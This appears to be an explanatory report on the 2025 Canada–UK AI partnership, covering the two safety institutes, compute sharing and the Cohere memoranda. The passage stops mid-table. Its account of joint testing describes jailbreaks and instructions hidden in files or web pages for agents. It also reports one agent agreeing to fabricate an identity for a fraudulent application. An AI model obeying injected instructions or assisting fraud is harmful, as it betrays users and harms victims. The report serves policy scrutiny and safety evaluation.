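# The June 2025 Canada–UK partnership on AI safety, computing and Cohere

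## What did Canada and the UK announce about AI in June 2025?

On 15 June 2025 Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, met in Ottawa and issued a joint statement on trade, technology, defence and security. In a paragraph on artificial intelligence (AI), they announced a partnership agreement between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. They also announced that each government would have a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses and governments. Two shorter passages, one under trade and one under national security, also mention AI.

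The meeting came just before the G7 summit in Alberta, and trade was high on the agenda. Mukherjee (2025), in *Canada, UK agree to establish trade working group, expand defense collaboration*, reported for Reuters that Carney was reaching out to allies because Canada's steel, aluminium and car industries faced US tariffs. Britain could replace only a little of the American market, as it took 3.6% of Canada's exports in 2024, mainly gold and energy products, and supplied 1.2% of its imports. The two countries had paused talks on a permanent trade deal early in 2024, with hormone-treated Canadian beef and British cheese among the sticking points, according to a Canadian Press story carried by the radio station CJME. The two leaders had already discussed AI and quantum technology when Carney visited London earlier in the year, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada.

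### The two institutes

The UK set up its institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, signed the foreword to its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It still lists among its research areas whether AI systems behave as intended, how people could keep control of systems that do not, and whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* was therefore partly wrong to conclude from the new name that the institute would turn from bias, free speech and the risks of AI to cybersecurity and crime.

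By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public compute, meaning the processors, memory, storage and networking needed to train and run AI models. Its most valuable asset is probably its early access to leading models, which AI companies let it test before release. The institute describes this as collaboration and lists no legal power to demand it. In June 2025 the institute belonged to the science department, which no longer exists. It moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, in July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

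François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, launched the Canadian institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024, a year after the UK's, with an initial C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the UK institute's budget.

The Canadian institute is part of the industry department, where a dedicated office does a small part of the work, handling policy and international contacts. The research is done elsewhere, in two streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that funds scientists in many countries, runs one stream, in which researchers choose their own questions. In the other, the National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, carries out projects that the government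 directs. The industry department's briefing for its minister, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), lists ten grants announced in June 2025, two larger projects launched that November and 13 government-directed projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and autonomous AI agents. The note does not give the number of staff.

Testing models was part of the Canadian institute's mandate from the start. But at its launch, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that Ottawa had not decided which risks to check for or whether to seek access to models before release. The partnership announced in June 2025 linked the UK's well-funded testing laboratory with a small Canadian office that works mostly through researchers at other organizations.

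### What a memorandum of understanding is

A memorandum of understanding sets out in writing what the parties intend to do, and usually creates no legal obligation. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is "voluntary, not legally binding", according to its closing line, and leaves future purchasing decisions open. Canada signed a further non-binding memorandum with Cohere in August 2025. A ministerial press secretary told BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, that the government had not yet awarded Cohere any contracts through it (*Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses within government*).

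A memorandum is still good evidence that two parties want to work together, though it doesn't show that they have. Some memoranda do lead to work. The Canadian institute's 13 government-directed projects run under one with the National Research Council, but that agreement had the backing of a public research agency and an institute with its own budget.

### The AI passages of the joint statement

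The UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025) has an economic half, the "Growth and Innovation Partnership", and a defence and security half. One of the eight paragraphs in the economic half covers AI. It opens with a shared aim to "deepen and explore new collaborations" on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) in support of national security. This is the only thing in the paragraph that the two countries simply agree to do together, and part of it is only an agreement to explore.

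The collaboration "will include" a partnership agreement between the institutes, to strengthen their existing joint work on AI safety and security. Carney and Starmer gave no terms or duration for the agreement, and the future tense leaves open whether anyone had signed it by then. Its contents remain unknown because no published text has come to light. When the two governments renewed their partnership in October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) traced it to an arrangement of May 2024 and to the "Growth and Innovation partnership signed in 2025", which is the name of the whole economic package, including semiconductors and nuclear energy. The renewal text does not separately mention a June 2025 agreement between the institutes.

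Cohere gets more space in the paragraph than the institutes do. Under the Canadian memorandum, the company "will collaborate" with the Canadian institute and develop its commitment to building data centres in Canada. Under the British one, it will expand its presence in the UK to support the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. These are the most concrete promises in the paragraph, but they concern what a private company will do, and such memoranda are seldom binding. The prime ministers added that both memoranda reflect "ongoing collaboration" on AI tools for security and intelligence, but did not describe it.

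In the joint statement's paragraph on trade, the two leaders agreed to establish an Economic and Trade Working Group, which had to report back to them within six months, by mid-December 2025. One of its tasks was to "explore cooperation" in developing critical minerals and "sovereign artificial intelligence infrastructure". The statement does not define that phrase, which normally means data centres and computing systems for AI that a country controls or can rely on. The governments did not agree to build, fund or share any infrastructure.

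The governments were more specific about critical minerals than about sovereign AI infrastructure. Both appear in the same clause about exploring cooperation, but only minerals also have their own paragraph, in which the governments undertake to map resources and processing capacity and to identify projects for joint investment. The two countries already had a memorandum on compute, from January 2024, but the prime ministers did not refer to it.

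Under "National Security", Carney and Starmer agreed to strengthen their joint work on secure communications and cryptography. They also agreed to "explore new research partnerships" to address gaps in AI security and to develop AI models that support national security. They did not say what the gaps were, but closing them would presumably mean making AI systems harder to attack or misuse. They named no organisation for either kind of research, so it is unclear whether the safety institutes were to take part.

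The paragraphs on semiconductors, quantum communications and digital public infrastructure relate to AI only indirectly. For example, chip design matters for training AI models, but the planned industrial research projects on chips are not presented as AI projects.

### How each government summarised it

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a readout, or official summary, of the meeting. It covers AI in one sentence, directly after the paragraph on defence and cybersecurity. According to the readout, the leaders "emphasized collaboration on AI systems to support our national security", and both the institutes' agreement and the Cohere memoranda were part of that collaboration. The joint statement's AI paragraph also opens with national security, but Carney's office left out the rest: the data centres, Cohere's growth in Britain and the UK's action plan. Anyone who read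 only the readout would take the Cohere memoranda for security arrangements, although two of the four main headings in the published UK memorandum are public services and talent.

The UK readout from Starmer's office, *PM meeting with Prime Minister Carney of Canada* (2025), does not mention the institutes or Cohere. It describes a "joint taskforce" that would speed up work on technology and AI to support growth and national security, and would also try to make progress on the wider free trade agreement. The joint statement does not mention this taskforce, but it is most likely the trade working group, since their duties overlap. If so, the UK readout gave AI a much larger place in the group's work than the joint statement did, where the group's only explicit AI task was to explore cooperation on infrastructure.

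### What the statement lacks

Carney and Starmer did not mention testing AI models together. This is a notable gap, because evaluation (structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold) is the UK institute's speciality, and the two institutes had already taken part in joint tests through an international network. The joint statement also sets no deadline for the institutes and includes no agreement to share compute. The earlier UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) was more specific, providing for staff secondments, shared priority access to a new British computing resource and a joint research programme. However, the June 2025 text covers thirteen subjects in a few pages, and the institutes' agreement may well include terms that its one-clause announcement omits.

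The prime ministers gave no funding figure for AI, which is the more telling omission because they did give figures for other items. They announced a joint investment of $14.8 million in biomanufacturing research and development. They also put $5.7 million over five years into the Common Good Cyber Fund, which supports civil society groups at high risk of digital repression.

Neither government named the currency of these sums, but they are almost certainly Canadian dollars, which Canadian government texts write with a plain dollar sign. The Government of Canada's *Governments of Canada and the United Kingdom advance partnership in biomanufacturing* (2023) describes an earlier programme in which Canada matched £10 million from the UK with "$16 million", which is about right in Canadian dollars but too much in American ones. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships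 with Canadian, UK governments* marks American sums as USD but leaves these two unmarked, which also suggests they are Canadian.

Both amounts are small by the standards of government spending, so the governments probably wouldn't have left out a figure for AI just because it was small. This suggests they had no new joint money for AI to announce that day. The institutes' first known joint funding, a C$1 million research partnership, came in July. BetaKit asked Cohere and Carney's office whether the Canadian memorandum included any financial commitment, but had no answer by the time it published. Canada had, however, already committed C$240 million to Cohere under its national compute strategy.

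### The separate instruments

Several of these documents have similar names or parties. For example, Canada has two memoranda with Cohere. The June memorandum concerns the Canadian institute and data centres. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) announced the August memorandum, which concerns the use of AI in the public service. The July research partnership, which the Government of Canada (2025) announced, includes CIFAR as well as the two institutes. The supercomputing agreement in the UK government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services* is between research computing bodies and does not involve the institutes.

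| Date | Instrument | Parties | Full text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Memorandum on compute | Canadian and UK governments | Yes |
| May 2024 | Science of AI Safety Partnership | Canadian and UK governments | Yes |
| 15 June 2025 | Joint statement | The two prime ministers | Yes |
| Announced 15 June 2025 | Partnership agreement on AI safety and security | Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK AI Security Institute | No known text |
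| Announced 15 June 2025 | Memorandum with Cohere | Canadian government, Cohere | No known text |
| Published 16 June 2025 | Memorandum with Cohere | UK government, Cohere | Yes |
| July 2025 | Alignment research partnership (on making AI systems act as intended) | The two institutes, CIFAR | No known text; news release only |
| 19 August 2025 | Memorandum on AI in the public service | Canadian government, Cohere | No known text; news release only |
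| December 2025 | Supercomputing agreement | UK National Supercomputing Centre, Canada's Digital Research Alliance | No known text; news release only |
| 13 October 2026 | Renewed AI security partnership | Canadian and UK governments | Announcement only |

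## What have the two safety institutes agreed to do, and what have they done?

The two governments have set out the cooperation between their institutes three times, in May 2024, June 2025 and October 2026, but the text of the 2025 agreement is not public. The main joint work on record is a research fund that both institutes contribute to, and two rounds of model testing that both took part in alongside other countries.

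### The promises of May 2024

Champagne and his British counterpart Donelan announced the Science of AI Safety Partnership six months before Canada launched its institute. They agreed in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* to share expertise in testing AI models and to look for other subjects for joint research. They also promised to "put measures in place" for professional exchanges and secondments, in which staff from one institute work temporarily at the other. The UK government went slightly further in its own notice, which lists "a new secondments initiative".

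The two institutes also intended to work with the US AI Safety Institute on "systemic AI safety", which the ministers defined as safeguarding the "societal systems into which AI is being deployed". A researcher in this field might study how a hospital or power grid copes when the AI it relies on fails, instead of studying the AI model alone.

The ministers also expected the institutes to contribute to international scientific reports on AI risk, and the governments to keep each other informed about their work on safety standards. Canada was still designing its institute, so much of the detail had to wait, and the two countries agreed to keep working toward a memorandum of understanding on AI safety.

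### The unpublished agreement of June 2025

The partnership agreement in the UK government's *Joint statement* (2025) may be the memorandum promised thirteen months earlier, but neither government is known to have said so.

In July 2026, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's website still had no link to an agreement with the UK, though it linked to one with Australia. The two governments added to the confusion in October 2026 by referring to a "partnership agreement first signed in 2024".

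Such agreements need not be secret, since the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is public in full. Canada and Australia had 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a joint work plan. They may exchange staff and develop testing tools together, but each pays its own costs and neither is legally bound. Canada's agreement with Britain may be quite different, since it is nine months older and involves a much larger institute.

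### The renewal of October 2026

The two governments renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, while Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was visiting London. Both issued the same text, which appears in *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Four weeks earlier, Carney had met Andy Burnham, by then the UK's prime minister, in Liverpool, where they agreed to deepen cooperation on frontier technologies, including safe AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney meets with Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2026).

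In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had already named Canada, France and Germany as "middle powers" with which the UK would work on AI security. The aim was to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The first of the renewal's three priorities is security standards. The governments want their standards to be compatible so that sound security practices are recognised and spread, and they will look for areas that need common international standards. Their national standards bodies had already begun to cooperate, signing a memorandum on AI with those of South Korea, Singapore and Australia in June 2026, according to *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (Jhoo, 2026).

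The second priority is sharing information. The governments will share sensitive reporting through channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They will also share lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient.

Under the third priority, technical cooperation, the two sides will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they pose and how to evaluate them. They will also explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". The governments attached no budget or deadline to any of the three priorities.

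### Have the institutes kept the 2024 promises?

| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Create ways to share expertise | Hold regular exchanges on methods; explore coordinated evaluations |
| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Explore staff exchanges |
| AI's effects on society | Research systemic AI safety with the US institute | Share lessons on domestic resilience |
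| Standards | Exchange information | Collaborate on compatible standards |
| Sensitive information | No provision | Use Five Eyes channels where appropriate |
| Further agreement | Work toward a memorandum | No mention |

The promise on staff has fared worst. In 2024, ministers undertook to make secondments possible, but 29 months later their successors were only exploring staff exchanges. There is no known public record of a secondment between the two institutes, and the word "exploring" suggests that no scheme was running yet. The renewal also omits the joint research programme with the US institute. It includes sharing lessons on resilience, which covers some of the same ground but is a smaller commitment.

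The institutes may be cooperating more than the public record shows. For example, neither government would publish a finding that an unreleased model could help someone attack a power grid. The Cabinet Office wrote of plans to "enhance" information-sharing arrangements, which implies that some already existed. The Five Eyes provision also goes further than Canada's memorandum with Australia, which does not authorise either side to share classified information.

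The staff secondments between the institutes have probably made little progress. The governments advertised them in 2024 and would have had little reason to hide a successful exchange, even if they kept quiet about the visiting staff's work. Secrecy is a better explanation for the missing test results, and the institutes may well share more information than they disclose.

The 2026 renewal is modest compared with the UK's agreement with Australia. Ministers signed that memorandum on 25 May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two sides aim to share information and testing practices, do joint research and support the international network of institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*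 says the agreement will also "open the door to staff exchanges".

After more than two years of partnership, Canada and the UK had much the same plans for staff exchanges as the UK had with Australia's new institute. The Canadian renewal is stronger than the Australian agreement on standards and sensitive information, but weaker on research. It mentions only coordinated evaluations, as something to explore, while joint research is one of the Australian agreement's three stated aims.

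### The Alignment Project

The clearest example of the two institutes working together is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK institute leads for research on making AI systems act as intended. On 30 July 2025, six weeks after the prime ministers met in Ottawa, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian institute would contribute C$1 million to the fund through CIFAR.

The fund opened with over £15 million (about C$29 million), so Canada's contribution was roughly 3% of it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the other backers, including two British public funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), Amazon Web Services, the AI company Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

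The project offers three kinds of support:

- **Grants** of up to £1 million for researchers in any relevant discipline, from computer science to cognitive science.
- **Computing**, in the form of up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, for experiments that university researchers could not normally afford.
- **Venture capital** from private investors, for companies that want to turn alignment research into products.

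The UK's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from researchers in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By the time it announced the awards in February 2026, new backers including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute had raised the total funding to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about ten times Canada's contribution.

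One of the 60 awards went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, but the institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

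The UK's AI Security Institute said in February that applications for a second round of the two institutes' best-documented joint project would open in the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### The four Canadian grants

Canada's money supports four projects at Canadian universities (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each receives $165,000 for one year, plus computing resources and expert support.

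Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study groups of AI agents that act without close supervision. Jin wants to prove limits on how badly such a group can behave. Testing alone cannot do this, because agents may interact in ways that no tester thought to try.

Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying whether retraining can fix a model that starts to misbehave after its release, for instance by learning to score well on a task without doing what its users wanted. Kong is developing statistical methods to establish when a little corrective training is enough to make the model trustworthy and when developers need more fundamental safeguards.

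Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, works on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in ten million conversations, a test of ten thousand will almost certainly miss it, but a popular model could still fail this way every day. Statisticians already have tools for estimating the odds of rare events, and Jiang plans to adapt them to language models.

The project of Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at Toronto, is less directly linked to safety. Researchers who train a model on ordinary text or images rarely know exactly what patterns the data contains, so they struggle to tell whether the model has learned them. Kahn will generate data from simulated particle physics, where the underlying rules are known, and use it to study how models learn and how they change as they get larger.

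Four one-year grants of $165,000 total $660,000, which leaves $340,000 of the $1 million that Canada announced. CIFAR may extend the projects for a second year, which could account for the difference. Extending two would bring the total to $990,000, but extending all four would bring it to $1.32 million. Brooks gives no breakdown of the $1 million.

The published grants suggest that Canada's contribution stayed in Canada. CIFAR awarded all four grants through the Canadian institute's research programme, as part of a scheme led by the UK institute. The researchers still benefit from the UK link if it gives them computing power and expert advice they would otherwise lack. But this is closer to two countries coordinating their grants than to two institutes doing research together.

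### Joint testing with other countries

Both institutes belong to an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI. Other members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the UK government announced that it had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and that the UK had become its coordinator. By July 2025 the network had run three joint testing exercises. The UK took part in all three and Canada in the last two.

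The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint testing exercise in October and November 2024, as Canada was launching its own institute. They gave the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests and compared their scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9%, well below the others. It rose to 96.2% after the teams found that they had used different limits on answer length and different methods of extracting the final answer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) mentions input from other members but does not name Canada.

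Canada joined the second exercise, which Singapore led in February 2025. The participants wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including French, Farsi and Kiswahili. The testers tried to obtain private information or help with crimes, among other things, and native speakers judged the answers.

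Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In several languages, including Cantonese and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions. The results are only indicative, because they come from a single run in each language and few people checked the answers.

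The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest. It tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, for which the Canadian team translated tasks and assessed results. The agents were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but had hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page that the agent would read.

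Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. When asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, one agent complied and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in that kind of technical failure. The teams also tried out two other AI models as automatic judges. These disagreed with the human assessors in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient.

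The UK institute led the other half, on cybersecurity. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two models on hacking challenges, and the Canadian institute was one of five bodies that analysed the transcripts. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes this division of work, which is the closest the two institutes are known to have come to testing a model together. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The analysts found faults in the test computers in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

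These exercises are not good evidence that the bilateral partnership has had an effect. The first two took place before the June 2025 agreement, and the third was probably under way by then. Singapore, Japan and Kenya did similar work as members of the same network, so Canada would very likely have taken part without a separate agreement with the UK.

At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network presented its first guide to good practice for independent evaluators, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. The Canadian institute published a related paper on what evaluators should disclose. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the paper advises evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone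 misuse a model, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful jailbreaks.

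## Do the two countries share computing power for AI?

Canada and the UK share expertise on running large computers, but there is no public evidence that either country gives the other's researchers time on its machines, or that they are building any machines together. Their compute agreement dates from January 2024. In their June 2025 joint statement, they included "sovereign artificial intelligence infrastructure" in a long list of new initiatives, but only told a trade working group to explore the subject.

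### The memorandum of January 2024

Donelan and Champagne signed the memorandum on compute in Ottawa on 30 January 2024, a few months before they announced the safety partnership. The text, published by DSIT (the British science department) as *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), covers four areas. The governments would explore how to give researchers and companies secure and affordable compute, perhaps together with like-minded countries. They would look for ways to reduce the energy use and carbon emissions of computing centres. They would also examine possible joint research projects, in fields such as climate science and biomedicine, and exchange information on training people to work in AI.

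The governments mostly promised to explore possibilities. Their firmest commitments are to promote energy efficiency and exchange information about training schemes, neither of which provides computing time. They stated that the memorandum was not legally binding and carried no financial obligations. They left "resource commitments and timing" to later work and are not known to have published any details since.

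The publicity was more ambitious than the memorandum. The UK government's *Dual agreements cement UK-Canada science and innovation ties* announced that the two countries would explore a "new shared resource" for joint AI research, a phrase that does not appear in the memorandum. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI*, called the memorandum "a new deal to share computing power" but added that the governments were still working out how the collaboration would operate.

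Donelan told Hemmadi that it made sense for governments to share compute because none of them could match what companies like Meta spend on it. That is a good argument for buying computers together, but the memorandum does not commit either country to do so. The UK also had far more to contribute, having promised £1.7 billion (C$2.89 billion) for new supercomputers, while Canada's AI strategy included C$40 million for research compute. Champagne had a more modest aim for the deal, which was to encourage companies that offer AI infrastructure to take part.

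### The promise of time on British supercomputers

The two countries made their only concrete promise of access to computing power in May 2024, as part of the safety partnership. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, they would take steps to share their "respective computational resources". The UK institute would also share its priority allocation on the UK's AI Research Resource with the Canadian institute for their joint research.

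The AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers for researchers and companies. It consists of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. Isambard-AI is very large. It has 5,444 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the work in training AI models, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). Running without a break, they would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year, a GPU hour being one chip running for one hour. In a 2026 open call, described in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the largest projects could request 1.4 million GPU hours, or about 3% of that total. (UKRI is short for UK Research and Innovation.)

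The promise was valuable because Canadian teams cannot normally apply for this computing time. UKRI's call is open only to researchers and developers based in the UK. Under the general rules in the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. A share of the UK institute's allocation would have given the Canadian institute another way to get computing time, but only for research the two institutes did jointly. The governments did not say how many hours the Canadian institute could use.

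There is no known public record of the Canadian institute using the allocation. This may be partly because the institute did not exist until November 2024 and Isambard-AI took longer to complete than planned. The full machine was due to be running by 30 September 2024, according to its project description, but at the end of June 2025 the UK government still wrote that it would "soon" be fully operational.

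A bigger reason is probably that the institutes have done little research together that would need a supercomputer. Their main joint project, the Alignment Project, offers cloud credits, so the four Canadian grants are more likely to come with commercial cloud computing than with time on Isambard-AI. Confidential tests of AI models could have gone unreported, but both governments would have wanted to announce an ordinary Canadian research project on a British supercomputer.

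### The trade working group

The Economic and Trade Working Group was to explore sovereign AI infrastructure, but it started without a settled agenda. The day after the joint statement, Rob Tinline, the British high commissioner to Canada, described its work as "a step back" to decide what the two countries wanted to talk about, The Logic reported in *Beef and cheese on the table*.

The group had still not met by 13 October, four months into the six that the prime ministers had allowed, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. When asked in September for the group's terms of reference, Chris Bryant, a British trade minister, repeated the wording of the joint statement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Trade* (2025). Asked on another occasion to place the group's report in the parliamentary library, he promised only to keep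 Parliament informed, according to the same website.

The group did meet before the end of the year, but it missed its deadline of mid-December. On 19 January 2026 Bryant wrote that the joint report was still under discussion with Canada and would be finalised "in due course" (Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Trade* (2026) reproduces the answer). In a second answer that day, also on Parallel Parliament, Bryant listed priorities for 2026:

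- rules of origin, which determine the country a product counts as coming from when it crosses a border
- critical minerals
- carbon border measures
- economic security
- defence procurement and trade

Bryant's list includes critical minerals but not AI infrastructure, although the joint statement mentioned both in the same clause. The omission may not be significant, because Bryant presented the list as only some of the priorities and also left out digital trade, which the prime ministers had expressly given to the group.

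The only official sign of progress comes from Carney's office, which said that he and Starmer, in a call in early 2026, discussed "progress being advanced" through the group on digital trade, critical minerals and sovereign AI infrastructure. This is weak evidence, because the office did not mention any project, site or sum of money, and official summaries of friendly calls seldom report a lack of progress.

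In June 2026 Bryant wrote that the group had met "a few times", most recently in April, and would meet again when needed, according to Parallel Parliament. Bryant did not mention the report. Neither government is known to have published one, so we don't know what the group concluded about AI infrastructure, if anything. The prime ministers may have received a report privately, since the joint statement did not require publication. When Carney met Burnham in September 2026, neither the Canadian prime minister's office nor the UK government mentioned the group or computing power in its summary.

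### The agreement with the Edinburgh supercomputing centre

The January 2024 memorandum led to an agreement between research bodies, rather than one through the trade group. In early November 2025, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada signed a memorandum with EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh. The Alliance, which is funded by the federal industry department, works to give Canadian researchers the computing and data services they need, according to its *About the Alliance*.

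EPCC (2025) says the agreement builds on the 2024 compute memorandum and follows 18 months of contact between the two organisations. That contact would have begun around May 2024, so officials or engineers must have taken up the memorandum within a few months.

The two organisations plan to compare how they run large computers for research, including their access models, which determine which researchers and companies can use a machine, and their schedulers, the software that decides which jobs run when. A better scheduler leaves fewer processors idle, so the same machine can do more research. The partners will also discuss secure environments for sensitive data and how to run data centres sustainably. Members of each organisation may sit on the other's review committees and expert panels, and a knowledge exchange programme was due to follow in 2026.

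Experts from both countries will "share ideas on how to build and run powerful computers", according to the UK government's press release of 12 December 2025. In the same release, Solomon, Canada's AI minister, says that the agreement "unlocks world-class computing power", but EPCC's account contains nothing about Canadians using British machines, or the reverse. A Canadian expert might advise a British panel, but that would not entitle Canadian researchers to run anything in Edinburgh.

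Solomon's claim is therefore misleading, at least based on what is public. Good advice could help both countries get more out of the computers they already have, but few people would take "unlocks" to mean that. The full text of the memorandum is not known to be public and could include access terms, but it would be odd for EPCC to describe the exchange of ideas about schedulers and leave out an offer of supercomputer time.

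Agreements like this one are a normal part of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's work. The Alliance says it signed a similar memorandum with the Australian Research Data Commons on sharing expertise in February 2025.

### The digital government memorandum

The Edinburgh agreement is easy to confuse with a memorandum that Solomon and Ian Murray, the British minister for digital government, signed on 9 December 2025 during a G7 ministers' meeting in Montréal. The UK government publicised both in the same press release. The title of the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) adds to the confusion, since "digital infrastructure" could mean data centres.

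The memorandum on "Cooperation in the Field of Digital Government and the Digital Economy" mainly concerns the digital systems behind public services. Under it, the two governments will tell each other what has worked when they use AI in public services, and exchange digital tools and designs for cloud services. A Canadian department might, for instance, reuse the design of a British online service, but it would still have to find its own computers to run the service on.

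This memorandum follows from the joint statement's promise on digital public infrastructure, not from the compute memorandum. Its announcement includes no commitment to share processors.

### Knowledge, machine time and joint construction

The Cabinet Office did not mention computing power when it announced the renewed safety partnership in October 2026. The governments neither repeated nor withdrew the 2024 promise about the AI Research Resource, so the Canadian institute may still be able to ask for a share of the UK institute's allocation.

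Seventeen days later, Canada made a much more definite arrangement with the European Union. It joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a network with 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories", according to *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026). Researchers and businesses in Canada will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful supercomputer in Germany, though they may not get it. The British promise of 2024 was much narrower, covering only one Canadian institute's joint research with the UK.

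Canada and the UK have announced no plan to build a computer together. That would be an even larger commitment, because they would have to agree on where to put it, who would pay and how to divide the time. Each is expanding its own capacity. In June 2025 the UK government cited a £1 billion commitment to increase its public compute twenty-fold within five years. Canada has a C$890 million programme to build a public AI supercomputer, and Solomon told McLauchlan that the government would choose its lead organisation early in 2027. Canada opened applications for that programme on the same day that the UK launched a fund to support British AI companies, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty*, but these were separate national schemes.

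Of the three forms of cooperation, only knowledge sharing is documented between Canada and the UK. A country that wants sovereign infrastructure could still take part in the other two, since it can own a supercomputer and let its allies use it. Solomon has said Canada would be open to making its new supercomputer part of the European network once the machine is ready.

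## What did Cohere and the two governments agree?

Cohere has one memorandum with the UK government and two with Canada's. Only the UK memorandum is public, and none of the three is known to commit a government to spend money. Canada has done much more for Cohere outside the memorandums, by subsidising its computing, buying its software and, in October 2026, announcing that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company.

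### The UK memorandum

The UK government published its memorandum on 16 June 2025. Each of the memorandum's four parts begins with something the parties "will" do, and three continue with things that "may", "might" or "could" follow.

| Part | "Will" | "May", "might" or "could" |
|---|---|---|
| Public sector adoption | Explore uses of AI tools across government | Look for ways to streamline administration and analyse data better, for example in health; pilot tools with government digital teams |
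| Talent | Train and attract AI specialists; Cohere supports two fellowship programmes and gives fellows its latest models | None |
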